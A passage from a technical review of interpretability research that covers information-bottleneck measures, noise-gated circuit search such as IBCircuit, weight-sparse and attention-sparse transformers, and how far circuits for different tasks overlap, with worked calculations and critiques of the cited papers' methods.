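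The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models went through both phases. They first gained information about the following tokens, then began losing information about the current ones at about the time their loss levelled off. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then fluctuated and drifted away from what Conklin and colleagues consider optimal compression.

Size can't be the only reason, because the smaller of two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion parameters, went through both phases, while the larger, with 6.9 billion, was still gaining information late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger model was undertrained, since the Pythia models were trained on only about 7.5% as many tokens as the smallest OLMo2 model.

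They also compared 47 open models from six families and found that the ratio $I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z)$ had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, but did not predict how well models followed precise instructions (0.07). Information about the current token correlated negatively with average performance (−0.38), and information about the following tokens had almost no correlation with it (0.08). The strongest predictor, at 0.76, was how well a model's vectors distinguished answers that people preferred from ones they rejected. Models from the same family are similar, so these are not 47 independent cases.

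Conklin and colleagues call a model optimally compressed when the ratio is close to 1. The IB optimum is below 1 if the input doesn't fully determine the target, because even the best representation then has to keep more than one bit about the input for each bit about the target. For example, suppose the input is one evenly split bit and the target matches it nine times in ten. Keeping the whole input then gives 0.53 bits about the target, and no representation has a ratio above 0.64. The next token is often uncertain, so the true limit for language is probably below 1 too. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is generally looser than the true one, which they couldn't compute for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens.

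Their estimator is also a soft kind of binning, so the objection from Goldfeld and colleagues applies. As long as different tokens never produce exactly the same vector, the vector identifies the token throughout training, and the true information about it doesn't fall. The tokens only become less distinct at the resolution of 100 soft bins. Halving the number of bins changed the values but not the pattern, so the clustering seems real. But the estimate ignores the lengths of the vectors and averages over all layers. It doesn't show where the relevant information travels, and a well-compressed model could still spread that information over all its edges.

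### Putting a price on what passes

Adding noise at one particular place makes it possible to measure how much information a trained network needs from there. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, did this for image classifiers. They chose one layer, left the weights alone, and put a gate on each number the layer produces. If $r$ is the number, its gated value is

$$\tilde r = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon .$$

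The noise $\varepsilon$ comes from a normal distribution with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $r$ over a data set. At $\lambda = 1$ the next layer receives $r$ unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ it receives only noise.

To derive the cost of a gate, first express the activation as the number of standard deviations it lies from its mean, $z = (r - \mu)/\sigma$. On the same scale, the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a given input, the gated value then has mean $\lambda z$ and standard deviation $1-\lambda$. The cost is the KL divergence between this distribution and the pure noise that a closed gate would send. For a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the divergence from the standard normal is $-\ln s + (s^2 + m^2 - 1)/2$. Substituting gives

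$$-\ln(1-\lambda) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 z^2 - 1\right] \text{ nats.}$$

With $z = 1$, the penalty is 0.64 bits for a half-open gate and 3.19 bits for a gate at 0.9. These are also the average penalties over the data set, because $z^2$ averages 1. For a more unusual activation, with $z = 3$, the half-open gate's penalty rises to 2.08 bits. The penalty goes to infinity as $\lambda$ approaches 1, the same problem that arises in deterministic networks.

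The average cost is an upper bound on the mutual information between the original activation and the gated one. How close the two quantities are depends on the activation's distribution. The table compares them for a normally distributed activation and for one that is equally likely to be exactly one standard deviation above or below its mean.

| Gate $\lambda$ | Average cost | Information passed, normal activation | Information passed, two-valued activation |
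|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 bits | 0.01 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.64 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.49 bits |
| 0.9 | 3.19 bits | 3.18 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 0.99 | 6.63 bits | 6.63 bits | 1.00 bits |

For normally distributed activations, the upper bound is tight when the gate is mostly open. For a yes-or-no signal like the one in IOI, the bound keeps rising long after the whole bit has got through. Adding up the bounds for many activations can overstate the total further, because information they share is counted more than once. Schulz and colleagues point out that treating activations as independent can only overestimate the information.

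For each image, they adjusted the gates to minimise the classification loss plus $\beta$ times the total information let through. The result is a map of how many bits the classifier needs from each part of the image. In a picture of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received almost none. For ResNet-50, one of the two classifiers, 62% of the highest-scoring pixels fell within the labelled object's bounding box, compared with 47% for the best earlier method and 17% for random scores.

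A value of zero information for a region at a layer guarantees that the network can classify the image without information from that region at that layer. The network might still use the information when no noise is present, as Schulz and colleagues note. Gating can also change the network's accuracy. With their preferred setting, the information per activation in ResNet-50 fell to about 4% of its starting value, but accuracy rose from 76.0% to 98.4%. Each image's gates were fitted using its correct label, so they could remove evidence for the wrong classes. A stronger penalty on information reduced it to under 1% of its starting value and accuracy to 42.7%.

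### From pixels to edges

*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of gate to look for circuits in language models. It puts a gate on each attention head or each edge, and sets the mean and spread of the noise from a batch of prompts. It then adjusts all the gates together to minimise the KL divergence between the full model's output and the noisy model's, plus $\beta$ times the information penalty. Finally, it keeps the heads or edges with the highest $\lambda$.

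The search resembles Edge Pruning but uses noise instead of corrupted prompts. Bian and colleagues consider this an advantage because researchers don't have to design corrupted prompts for each new task. With noise, a closed gate removes everything that varies across the batch, including which names appear, whereas a matched corrupted prompt removes only the difference the researcher chose. As in mean ablation, the constant part of an edge's signal still gets through, here without a penalty.

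The formula that Bian and colleagues print for the information cost can't be right. For $n$ gated components with activations $h_i$, their Equation 9 is

$$-\frac{\log A}{n} + \frac{A^2 + B^2 - 1}{2n}, \qquad A = -\sum_i (1-\lambda_i), \qquad B = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i(h_i - \mu_i)}{\sigma_i}.$$

Every $\lambda_i$ is between 0 and 1, so $A$ is negative and has no real logarithm. The appendix correctly derives the same expression for each component as the one above, then averages it over the components. The last step wrongly replaces a sum of logarithms with the logarithm of a sum and gives that sum a minus sign. It also replaces sums of squares with squares of sums and counts the $-1$ once instead of $n$ times.

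Removing the minus sign wouldn't fix the formula. If two gates are half open, with one activation a standard deviation above its mean and the other a standard deviation below, the correct average penalty is 0.44 nats. With $A = 1$ instead of $-1$, and $B = 0$ because the two activations cancel, the printed formula gives zero, as if both gates were closed. The mistake may be only in the write-up, and the code could still use the correct sum. But it isn't clear from the paper which penalty the experiments minimised, and anyone who reimplements the method should use the sum over components.

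### What IBCircuit found

Bian and colleagues tested the method on IOI and on Greater-Than, where the model must complete an end year so that it is later than the start year. The search needs no corrupted prompts, but the tests replace activations outside the circuit with activations from randomly chosen corrupted prompts. The scores therefore depend on the usual kind of baseline, and the search and the test remove different things.

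The best results are for edges in GPT-2 small. On both tasks, the circuits came closer to the full model's output than ACDC and EAP circuits of the same size. On Greater-Than, even very small circuits gave the correct years at least 0.5 more total probability than the incorrect ones, with a KL divergence below 0.15.

When IBCircuit put gates on heads instead of edges, its results were mixed. On IOI, it had the largest logit difference when circuits were small, but other methods overtook it above 90 heads. On Greater-Than, it did about as well as ACDC above 70 heads and worse with few heads. ACDC also recovered more of the Greater-Than circuit that earlier researchers had found. Bian and colleagues suggest that the task is harder for their method because many different years are correct, but that can't fully explain the result, since the method did well on the same task with edges.

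The paper compares IOI circuits in GPT-2 XL that keep 30,000 to 70,000 of the model's 2,235,025 edges, or 1.3–3.1%. It describes this range as approximately 97–98.5%, which must refer to the edges removed. It reports both a better logit difference than EAP and performance "comparable to EAP". The second comparison was probably meant to be with EAP-IG, which the paper also tests. Tens of thousands of edges is a lot for IOI, but the range comes from a comparison between methods and isn't an estimate of the fewest edges that would work.

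It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from the IB principle. ACDC and EAP score edges one at a time, so any method that adjusts all the edges together might beat them. The paper doesn't include Edge Pruning, which would have been the natural comparison. Two experiments with heads on Greater-Than test the question more directly. Bian and colleagues found worse circuits above about 45 heads when they replaced the noise with the type of mask that Edge Pruning uses, and above 20 heads when they replaced the information cost with a penalty on the number of open masks. Removing the information cost altogether only slightly changed how well the method recovered the known IOI circuit, whereas removing the requirement to match the model's output made recovery much worse. The information cost seems to help, but most of the performance comes from matching the model's output.

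### Reading a gate on an edge

A gate limits all the information that passes through an edge, whether or not it is relevant to the task, so an open gate doesn't show that the edge carries a lot of task information. An edge might carry the repeated name's position along with the topic, the sentence length and both names. One gate lets all of this through together, and the penalty applies to all of it. Only the objective's requirement to match the model's output separates relevant information from the rest, and that requirement applies to the whole circuit, not to any single edge.

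The value of $\lambda$ also depends on how the signal is spread across an edge's numbers. Suppose two edges carry the same bit, and the reader must recover it correctly 99.9% of the time. On the first edge, all 768 numbers move one standard deviation up or down with the bit. On the second, only one number does, and the other 767 vary for unrelated reasons. Averaging over the first edge's numbers cancels most of the noise, so a gate of 0.10 is enough, while the second edge needs 0.76. Ranking by $\lambda$ would therefore put the second edge far above the first, although both carry the same bit.

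The bit counts differ even more. The bottleneck counts about 17 bits in total for the first edge and about 1.8 bits for each of the second edge's 768 numbers, or roughly 1,360 bits, because a single gate has to open for the unrelated numbers too. With a separate gate for each number, the second edge's total would be 1.8 bits. The second case is more realistic for the IOI circuit, where the signals Merullo and colleagues traced between heads used only one or two directions. A separate gate for each direction would handle such signals better than one gate per edge, provided the gates followed the directions the model uses rather than the 768 separate numbers.

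Gates on edges also lack the guarantee that Schulz and colleagues had. They gated a whole layer of an image classifier, so all information from the input had to pass through the gates to reach the output. In a transformer, information blocked on one edge can take another route, so a closed gate shows only that the model can do without that edge while the other gates are open.

A search that minimises the information penalty will tend to keep one of two equivalent edges and discard the other, even if the original model uses both equally. Suppose two edges each carry the same bit in a single number, and the component that receives both signals can combine them. At 99.9% accuracy, the penalty is 2.7 bits with both gates open to 0.69, but 1.8 bits with one open to 0.76 and the other closed. A circuit found this way can be a good answer to how few edges would be enough, but it will make the signal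 look more concentrated than it is in the model.

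## Models trained to communicate through few connections

Searches with gates look for a small circuit in a model that was not trained to have one. Researchers can instead train a model to use few connections, either by limiting how many it has or by penalizing their use. This should make small circuits easier to find, but the resulting model may work differently from an ordinary one.

### Holding most weights at zero

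Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell during training from 100% to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

Their graph is much finer than the head-level graph of GPT-2 small. A node is one MLP neuron, one number in a head's query, key or value, or a read or write of one number in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one number from the stream and writes to another gives three nodes (the read, the neuron and the write) and two edges.

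Gao and colleagues add one dense part to the model, a table that adjusts the output scores using only the current token, so that the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has 4.2 million entries, more than the number of nonzero weights in some of the sparse models.

They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they learned a mask over the nodes that minimised the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. They set nodes outside the circuit to their average value over the training data. The usual target was a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the right token. They measured the size of a circuit as the number of edges between the remaining nodes.

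Circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted its training text equally well. Cutting only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits passed a test of necessity as well as sufficiency.

When Gao and colleagues set a larger share of a model's weights to zero while keeping its total size fixed, its circuits became smaller but its predictions became worse. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues don't expect such sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

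### Two circuits small enough to read

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening quote, copies its type and raises the score of the matching closing quote. The two neurons and the two channels that the head uses have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so most of their edges serve other functions.

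A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, and a later head applies a threshold to this average to detect a nested list. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 edges in total, and it omits further components with another 1,217 edges.

Gao and colleagues used the fact that averaging is a crude way to count brackets to predict the model's errors. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average, and it made the model close a flat list with two brackets. A very long nested list should dilute the average, and the model closed such lists with only one bracket. The full model also made the second error, which is better evidence that the circuit describes the model than a good score on the original task would be.

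### Fewer edges without fewer nodes

Part of the sixteenfold difference could come from how edges are defined. Suppose ten neurons can each take input from the same 20 numbers. A dense model has 200 edges between the numbers and the neurons, while a model with 90% of its weights set to zero has about 20. By this count, the sparse circuit is ten times smaller, even if the task uses the same neurons in both models.

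Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found nearly this result in image classifiers. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of a trained vision transformer's weights, retrained the rest, and looked for the nodes behind the model's decisions about each of 100 classes. The circuits had about three times fewer weights than the dense model's at 70% pruning, and about nine times fewer at 90%. But they did not have fewer nodes. When Zhang compared circuits that reproduced their own model's decisions equally well, the dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes, and those of the four main pruned models contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more.

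Language models trained to be sparse still have an advantage when circuits are measured in nodes, though. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison counting nodes on three tasks in simple English. The sparse models had smaller circuits for choosing a pronoun to match a name and for a simplified version of IOI. On the third task, choosing between a question mark and a period, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

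The results may differ because Gao and colleagues imposed sparsity during training, while Zhang removed weights from a model that had already learned its task. They may also differ because Gao and colleagues kept far fewer weights than Zhang, who kept at least 10%.

### When the search invents the circuit

Drori's main concern is that a search can create circuits in sparse models too, as one did in Wei and colleagues' untrained speech encoder. To test this, Drori changed the pronoun task to require "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No good model of English would do this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability above 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was only slightly harder.

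In the simplified IOI task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had different genders. A circuit can get all of these sentences right by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name, but this shortcut fails when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on mixed-gender sentences and 81% on same-gender ones, so it wasn't using the shortcut. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences.

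Normalisation makes such circuits easier to find. Removing most nodes makes the vector in the residual stream smaller, and the final normalisation then scales it up more than in the full model. A few nodes that each contribute a little to the right answer can therefore appear to be enough. When Drori kept the scale from the full model, the circuits became much larger. Zhang limited this amplification for the same reason.

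Drori replaced cut nodes with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. These failures therefore don't apply directly to the original circuits. Drori also stresses that they concern the search, not the sparse training.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, in which every value that supposedly doesn't matter must be replaceable with its value on other inputs. They also found that patching from matched prompts was too easy a test, because it misses whatever the prompts share. In one task, for example, both prompts use the same variable name, so the test misses the part of the circuit that copies it.

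### What one weight is for

A circuit describes what an edge does in one task, but the edge could do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask whether a single weight has one describable role across all the text a model was trained on. They tested nonzero weights in MLP blocks as follows:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
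2. Show these places to a language model and ask for a short rule, written as Python code, that picks them out. Repeat this to get 100 candidate rules.
3. Remove the weight everywhere except where the rule holds, and measure how much of the damage this undoes (the recovery).
4. Remove the weight everywhere except where the rule does not hold, and measure the same thing (the inverse).

A rule passes if its recovery is at least 75%, its inverse is at most 25%, and it holds at no more than half of all positions. For example, suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If keeping the weight only where the rule holds reduces that increase to 0.0001, the recovery is 90%. If keeping it only where the rule doesn't hold reduces the increase to 0.0008, the inverse is 20%, so the rule passes if it also meets the limit on positions. Without that limit, a rule that held almost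 everywhere would score well on both measures.

One weight in the OpenAI model had the rule "the current token is 'import' or 'from'", with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. A neuron that responds to numbers in general had nine nonzero input weights, some of which had separate rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, so the weights had more specific roles than the neuron itself.

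Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested each rule on text they had not used to choose it. For the strictest score, they used ten separate samples of such text and required the average to be reliably high.

| Model | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model of simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
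| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a success rate of 12–31% for the sparse models, which matches neither column. The rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stays the same.

A much larger share of nonzero weights passes the strictest test in Drori's sparse model than in the dense one, but the dense model has more passing weights in total. The two models have the same architecture, and about 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero. For every 10,000 weights, the sparse model therefore has about 200 nonzero ones, of which about 19 pass. The dense model has about 150 that pass and nearly 10,000 that don't. Sparse training seems to remove weights that fail the test more than it creates weights that pass.

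Most weights fail the test even in the sparse models. Some of these may have a clear role that the rules can't express, since the rules mostly depend on one token and its neighbours. The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

### Charging attention for what it sends

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, limited how much information attention can carry rather than the number of weights. The work later appeared at the machine learning conference ICML as *Transformers as Communication Systems*. The model is a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats them as tokens. It has 12 layers with three heads each and sorts photographs into 100 classes.

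Murphy put a separate bottleneck on the output of each of the 36 heads. A small network turns the head's output into a mean and a spread for several numbers, the model samples those numbers, and a second small network turns the samples back into an output. As in Schulz and colleagues' method, the penalty is the distribution's KL divergence from pure noise, weighted by $\beta$ and added to the classification loss. But Murphy applied the penalty while training the model, so it affects what the model learns.

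Without attention, the model classifies each patch separately and averages the results. It still reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for an unmodified model. Messages carrying about one nat for every ten patches added one or two percentage points, and about one nat per patch added roughly two more. With the bottlenecks in place but no penalty on information, accuracy was within about one point of the unmodified model's.

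The number of active heads rose as the information penalty $\beta$ fell, from one at $\beta = 10$ to four at $\beta = 4$, fourteen at $\beta = 1$ and all 36 at $\beta = 0.01$. Murphy counted a head as active if its message carried more than 0.01 nats for at least one patch, so these counts are generous. The single head active at $\beta = 10$ was in the last layer, and 99% of its messages carried less than half a nat.

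The message that head sends to a patch seems to encode whether similar patches occur elsewhere in the image. Murphy tested this by copying a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places in the same image, and the message moved further in the same direction as the number of copies grew. All three models trained at $\beta = 10$ from different random starts had an active head that responds to repetition. One of the four heads at $\beta = 4$ behaved the same way, but another that Murphy tested did not respond systematically to the copies.

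These are good measurements of what the trained models send, but the task needs little communication, since attention accounts for only nine percentage points of accuracy. In IOI, a model without attention would have no information about either name at the end of the sentence. The penalty also applies to a head's entire output, so the results show which heads communicate but not which later components use their output.

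### Thinning attention after training

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started with trained models instead. In their work, an edge is a link from one token to another within a single attention head. They gave each such link a gate that is either open or closed, with a probability of being open of

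$$\sigma(q_i^\top k_j),$$

where $q_i$ is the query at the reading position, $k_j$ is the key at the position it reads, and $\sigma$ converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. A closed gate blocks the link completely, whereas ordinary attention always gives every earlier token at least a tiny weight.

Training then continued with the aim of minimising the expected number of open gates, subject to the loss on ordinary text staying below a set limit. The pressure to close gates increased when the loss was below the limit and eased when it rose above it.

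| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Attention edges still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

For GPT-2 small, the texts were 64 tokens long, so 0.22% is only five to nine links per head, depending on whether the total includes links to later tokens, which the model can never use. Across all 144 heads, each token still has an average of 10 to 20 links. Attention in the new model is very sparse within each head, but a token can still receive information by many routes.

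Draye and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of components that preserved 90% of the logit difference on several tasks, including IOI. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than the originals. On a task of copying a string of letters, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the extra training and 9 after.

The reduction is smaller for heads because one head can use many links. Draye and colleagues derived the circuits from scores for single prompts and, for each model, reported results from the ablation method, zero or mean, that gave the smaller circuit. Scores averaged over many prompts gave largely similar results.

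### What this implies for ordinary models

A sparse model that solves a task shows that a few connections can be enough, but not that a model trained in the usual way uses the same few, or only a few. Draye and colleagues give a clear counterexample with two small transformers that both add two-digit numbers correctly. The one trained with a penalty on attention edges reads the digits it has to add, then the carry only when there is one, while the ordinary one spreads information about each digit over all the tokens.

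Starting from a trained model brings the sparse version closer to the original, but the extra training can move information onto different connections. Draye and colleagues say that limiting each token to its few strongest attention links, without retraining, breaks a model's performance. If so, the ordinary model depends on its weaker links, even though a retrained one can work without most of them.

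Gao and colleagues made the most direct attempt to connect sparse and dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP block. Training also required hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, to give the same output as the dense model.

They then changed the number that represents quote type in the sparse model from its double-quote value towards its single-quote value, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar change on a second task, predicting a colon at the end of a line of code, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

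The experiment shows that the dense model represents quote type in a direction that the sparse model helps to find. But training forced the two models to correspond, and a change to one number in the sparse model becomes a change to the dense model's whole vector, so the dense model could still write and read that direction through hundreds of edges.

A more direct test would be to take the attention links that survive in Draye and colleagues' sparse GPT-2, keep only those links in the original GPT-2 with its weights unchanged, and measure how much of its behaviour remains. If the original still worked with these links but not with random sets of the same size, the extra training would mostly have exposed connections that the original already relied on. If it failed with the surviving links, the sparse circuit would be a new solution to the same task.

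## How far the circuits of different tasks overlap

A model that uses a few hundred edges for one task might use mostly the same edges for other tasks, or a different few hundred. Researchers who compared circuits across tasks have found everything from near-complete overlap to almost none, largely because they counted different units and used different baselines.

### Structure and function

Structural overlap measures how many parts two circuits share. The usual measure is the Jaccard index (the number of nodes or edges in both circuits divided by the number in either), which many papers call intersection over union. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 of them score 0.56, which is lower than one might expect. The index also can't exceed the ratio of the smaller circuit's size to the larger's, so a circuit of 100 edges entirely contained in one of 1,000 scores 0.1.

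Two circuits can share all their nodes but few of their edges. Twenty nodes in a row, each with an edge to every later one, have 190 edges. If two circuits both use all twenty nodes but each has 30 edges chosen at random, their overlap is 1 for nodes and about 0.09 for edges.

Functional overlap measures how well one task's circuit performs another task. To test task B's circuit on task A, researchers keep only the edges in B's circuit and calculate faithfulness using A's clean and corrupted prompts.

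Researchers can also cut task B's circuit and measure how much this harms task A. A circuit is specific if cutting it harms its own task more than others. A related property, consistency, is how much of the circuit recurs across examples of the same task.

### Chance, and the limit set by noise

If two circuits each contain a random share $p$ of the graph, a share $p^2$ of the graph belongs to both and a share $2p - p^2$ belongs to at least one. The expected Jaccard index is therefore about

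$$\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

Large circuits overlap more than small ones even if the tasks are unrelated. For two circuits of the same size chosen at random, the expected intersection over union (the parts they share divided by the parts in either) is about 0.013 for circuits with 2.5% of the edges, 0.05 for circuits with 10% of the components, and 0.18 for circuits with 30%.

Even two tasks that use the same edges will usually have a measured overlap well below 1, because a search finds a slightly different circuit in each sample of prompts. Suppose two tasks use the same 100 edges, but each search finds a random 60 of them and adds 40 irrelevant edges from a large graph. The two circuits would share about 36 edges and have a Jaccard index of about 0.22.

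A better ceiling is the split-half overlap, which researchers measure by dividing one task's prompts into two halves, running the same search on each, and comparing the resulting circuits. Any difference between these circuits comes from sampling or the search itself. If the circuits of two tasks overlap as much as those from two halves of one task, researchers can't tell the tasks apart by their circuits. This ceiling may be slightly too low, because a circuit found from half the prompts should be noisier than one found from the full set.

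### Reused components

Early results suggested that different tasks reuse many of the same components. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit with its circuit for naming the colour of one object in a list, and found that 78% of the attention heads were shared. If the two circuits were the same size, that would be a Jaccard index of 0.64. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani also cite Lan and colleagues, who found a shared sub-circuit for related sequence-continuation tasks, and Mondorf and colleagues, who found overlapping circuits for similar string-editing operations.

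These researchers took shared components as evidence that the tasks use the same algorithm. But two circuits could also share a component because the model needs it for everything, and similar tasks can't show which explanation is right. Li and Subramani therefore included tasks with little in common: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating Boolean expressions, IOI, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering easy and hard science questions from a set called ARC. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and followed the same procedure for each task:

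1. For each of 1,000 examples, score every attention head and MLP block with EAP-IG and keep the top 10%.
2. Define the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of these single-example circuits.
3. Set the whole circuit to zero and measure the loss of accuracy on 200 new examples, both for this task and for the other five.

The component circuits were consistent within each task, and in the median case the task's circuit accounted for 88.6% of each example's circuit. However, the circuits of different tasks overlapped, with an average Jaccard index of 0.56, and they weren't specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit by setting its components to zero lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. The difference was 1.6 points when the components were set to their averages over corrupted prompts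 instead.

### How much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks

The overlap of 0.05 expected for random circuits of this size is too low a baseline for judging an overlap of 0.56, because EAP-IG strongly favours MLP blocks and the models have few of them. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, each task's circuit contains between 19 and 24 of the blocks, so any two circuits must share most of them.

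A fairer baseline uses random circuits with as many heads and as many MLP blocks as the real ones. The table gives the approximate average overlap between tasks in two models, calculated from the circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report.

| Model | Random components | Random, with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks | Actual circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

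In Gemma-2-2B, most of the overlap arises because the circuits tend to include MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the overlap is about twice what that tendency would produce, so the tasks seem to share particular components. Seventeen components belong to all six of that model's circuits, and 14 of them are MLP blocks.

The preference for MLP blocks also makes the 0.7-point difference less surprising, because zeroing 19 or more of a model's 26 MLP blocks would probably ruin almost any task, whichever task's circuit the blocks came from. The result shows that these circuits are too broad to isolate a task, but it doesn't show that the model solves all six tasks in the same way.

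It also complicates the test of whether the circuits matter. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of components from outside it, which they describe as having the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. But the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, which leaves none for the control. For circuits like this one, some of the extra damage from removing the circuit may come from removing more MLP blocks than in the control.

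### Specific neurons that rarely recur

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with single MLP neurons and got nearly the opposite result. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons. The Jaccard index between two tasks' neurons was at most 0.19 in any model, except for the two sets of science questions, where it was 0.35–0.56.

But the neuron circuits weren't consistent across examples of the same task. In the median case, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only 3.9% of each example's circuit. Almost none recurred in 85% of the examples. The 3.9% is still more than chance would produce, because if each circuit were a random 10% of neurons, practically none would recur in half of 1,000 examples.

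The very low overlap between tasks partly reflects differences in circuit size. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for hard science questions has 173 neurons and the one for colour questions has 6,874, so their Jaccard index couldn't exceed 0.025 even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one. The reported sizes imply that the science circuit shares at least 35 neurons (about a fifth of its total), on average, with each of the four circuits for other kinds of task, whereas about two would be expected by chance. Yet the corresponding Jaccard index is only about 0.01.

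IOI was an exception to the specificity of neuron circuits, because removing its circuit left accuracy unchanged. A related experiment by Li and Subramani suggests why. They built circuits for Gemma-2-2B from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12–20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between sentences.

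A task that involves many different names may need different neurons for different names, so low consistency doesn't always mean that a search is noisy. A rule that keeps only neurons that recur will discard these name-specific neurons.

Feature circuits were otherwise much like neuron circuits. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a task's own features reduced its accuracy by 28.3% more of its original accuracy than removing another task's features did. The difference was 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. On average, recurring features made up 17.3% of each example's circuit, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and most of that gap came from addition. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits.

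### The same task, searched two ways

The search method can affect a circuit more than the task does. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the same difference in activations by a modified gradient. This gradient treats attention weights and normalisation scales as constants, so that the total credit for an answer stays the same as it passes down through the layers. For the same task, the circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more than twice as much as the circuits that the two methods found for the same task.

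A large overlap between the circuits of different tasks may partly come from the method used to find them. With RelP, the component circuits of different tasks overlapped by about 0.38 instead of 0.56. The 0.23 figure is not a ceiling for comparisons between tasks, because it reflects the two methods' different biases, which a comparison between two halves of the same data would avoid.

RelP also changed the result on specificity, but only in the two Gemma models. In those models, RelP circuits contain far fewer MLP blocks than EAP-IG circuits do, and removing a task's own circuit did about 13 points more damage than removing another task's. In the Llama and Qwen models, the difference stayed between −1.0 and 1.1 points, so the average of 5.4 points describes neither group well. The Gemma results support the view that EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks hides some specificity, though that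 can't be the whole explanation for the other three models.

### Arithmetic and language

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared the circuits of ten tasks, prompted by neuroscientific evidence that people process language and arithmetic in largely separate parts of the brain. They used EAP-IG with 500 prompt pairs per task to select the top 2.5% of edges as each task's circuit in three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

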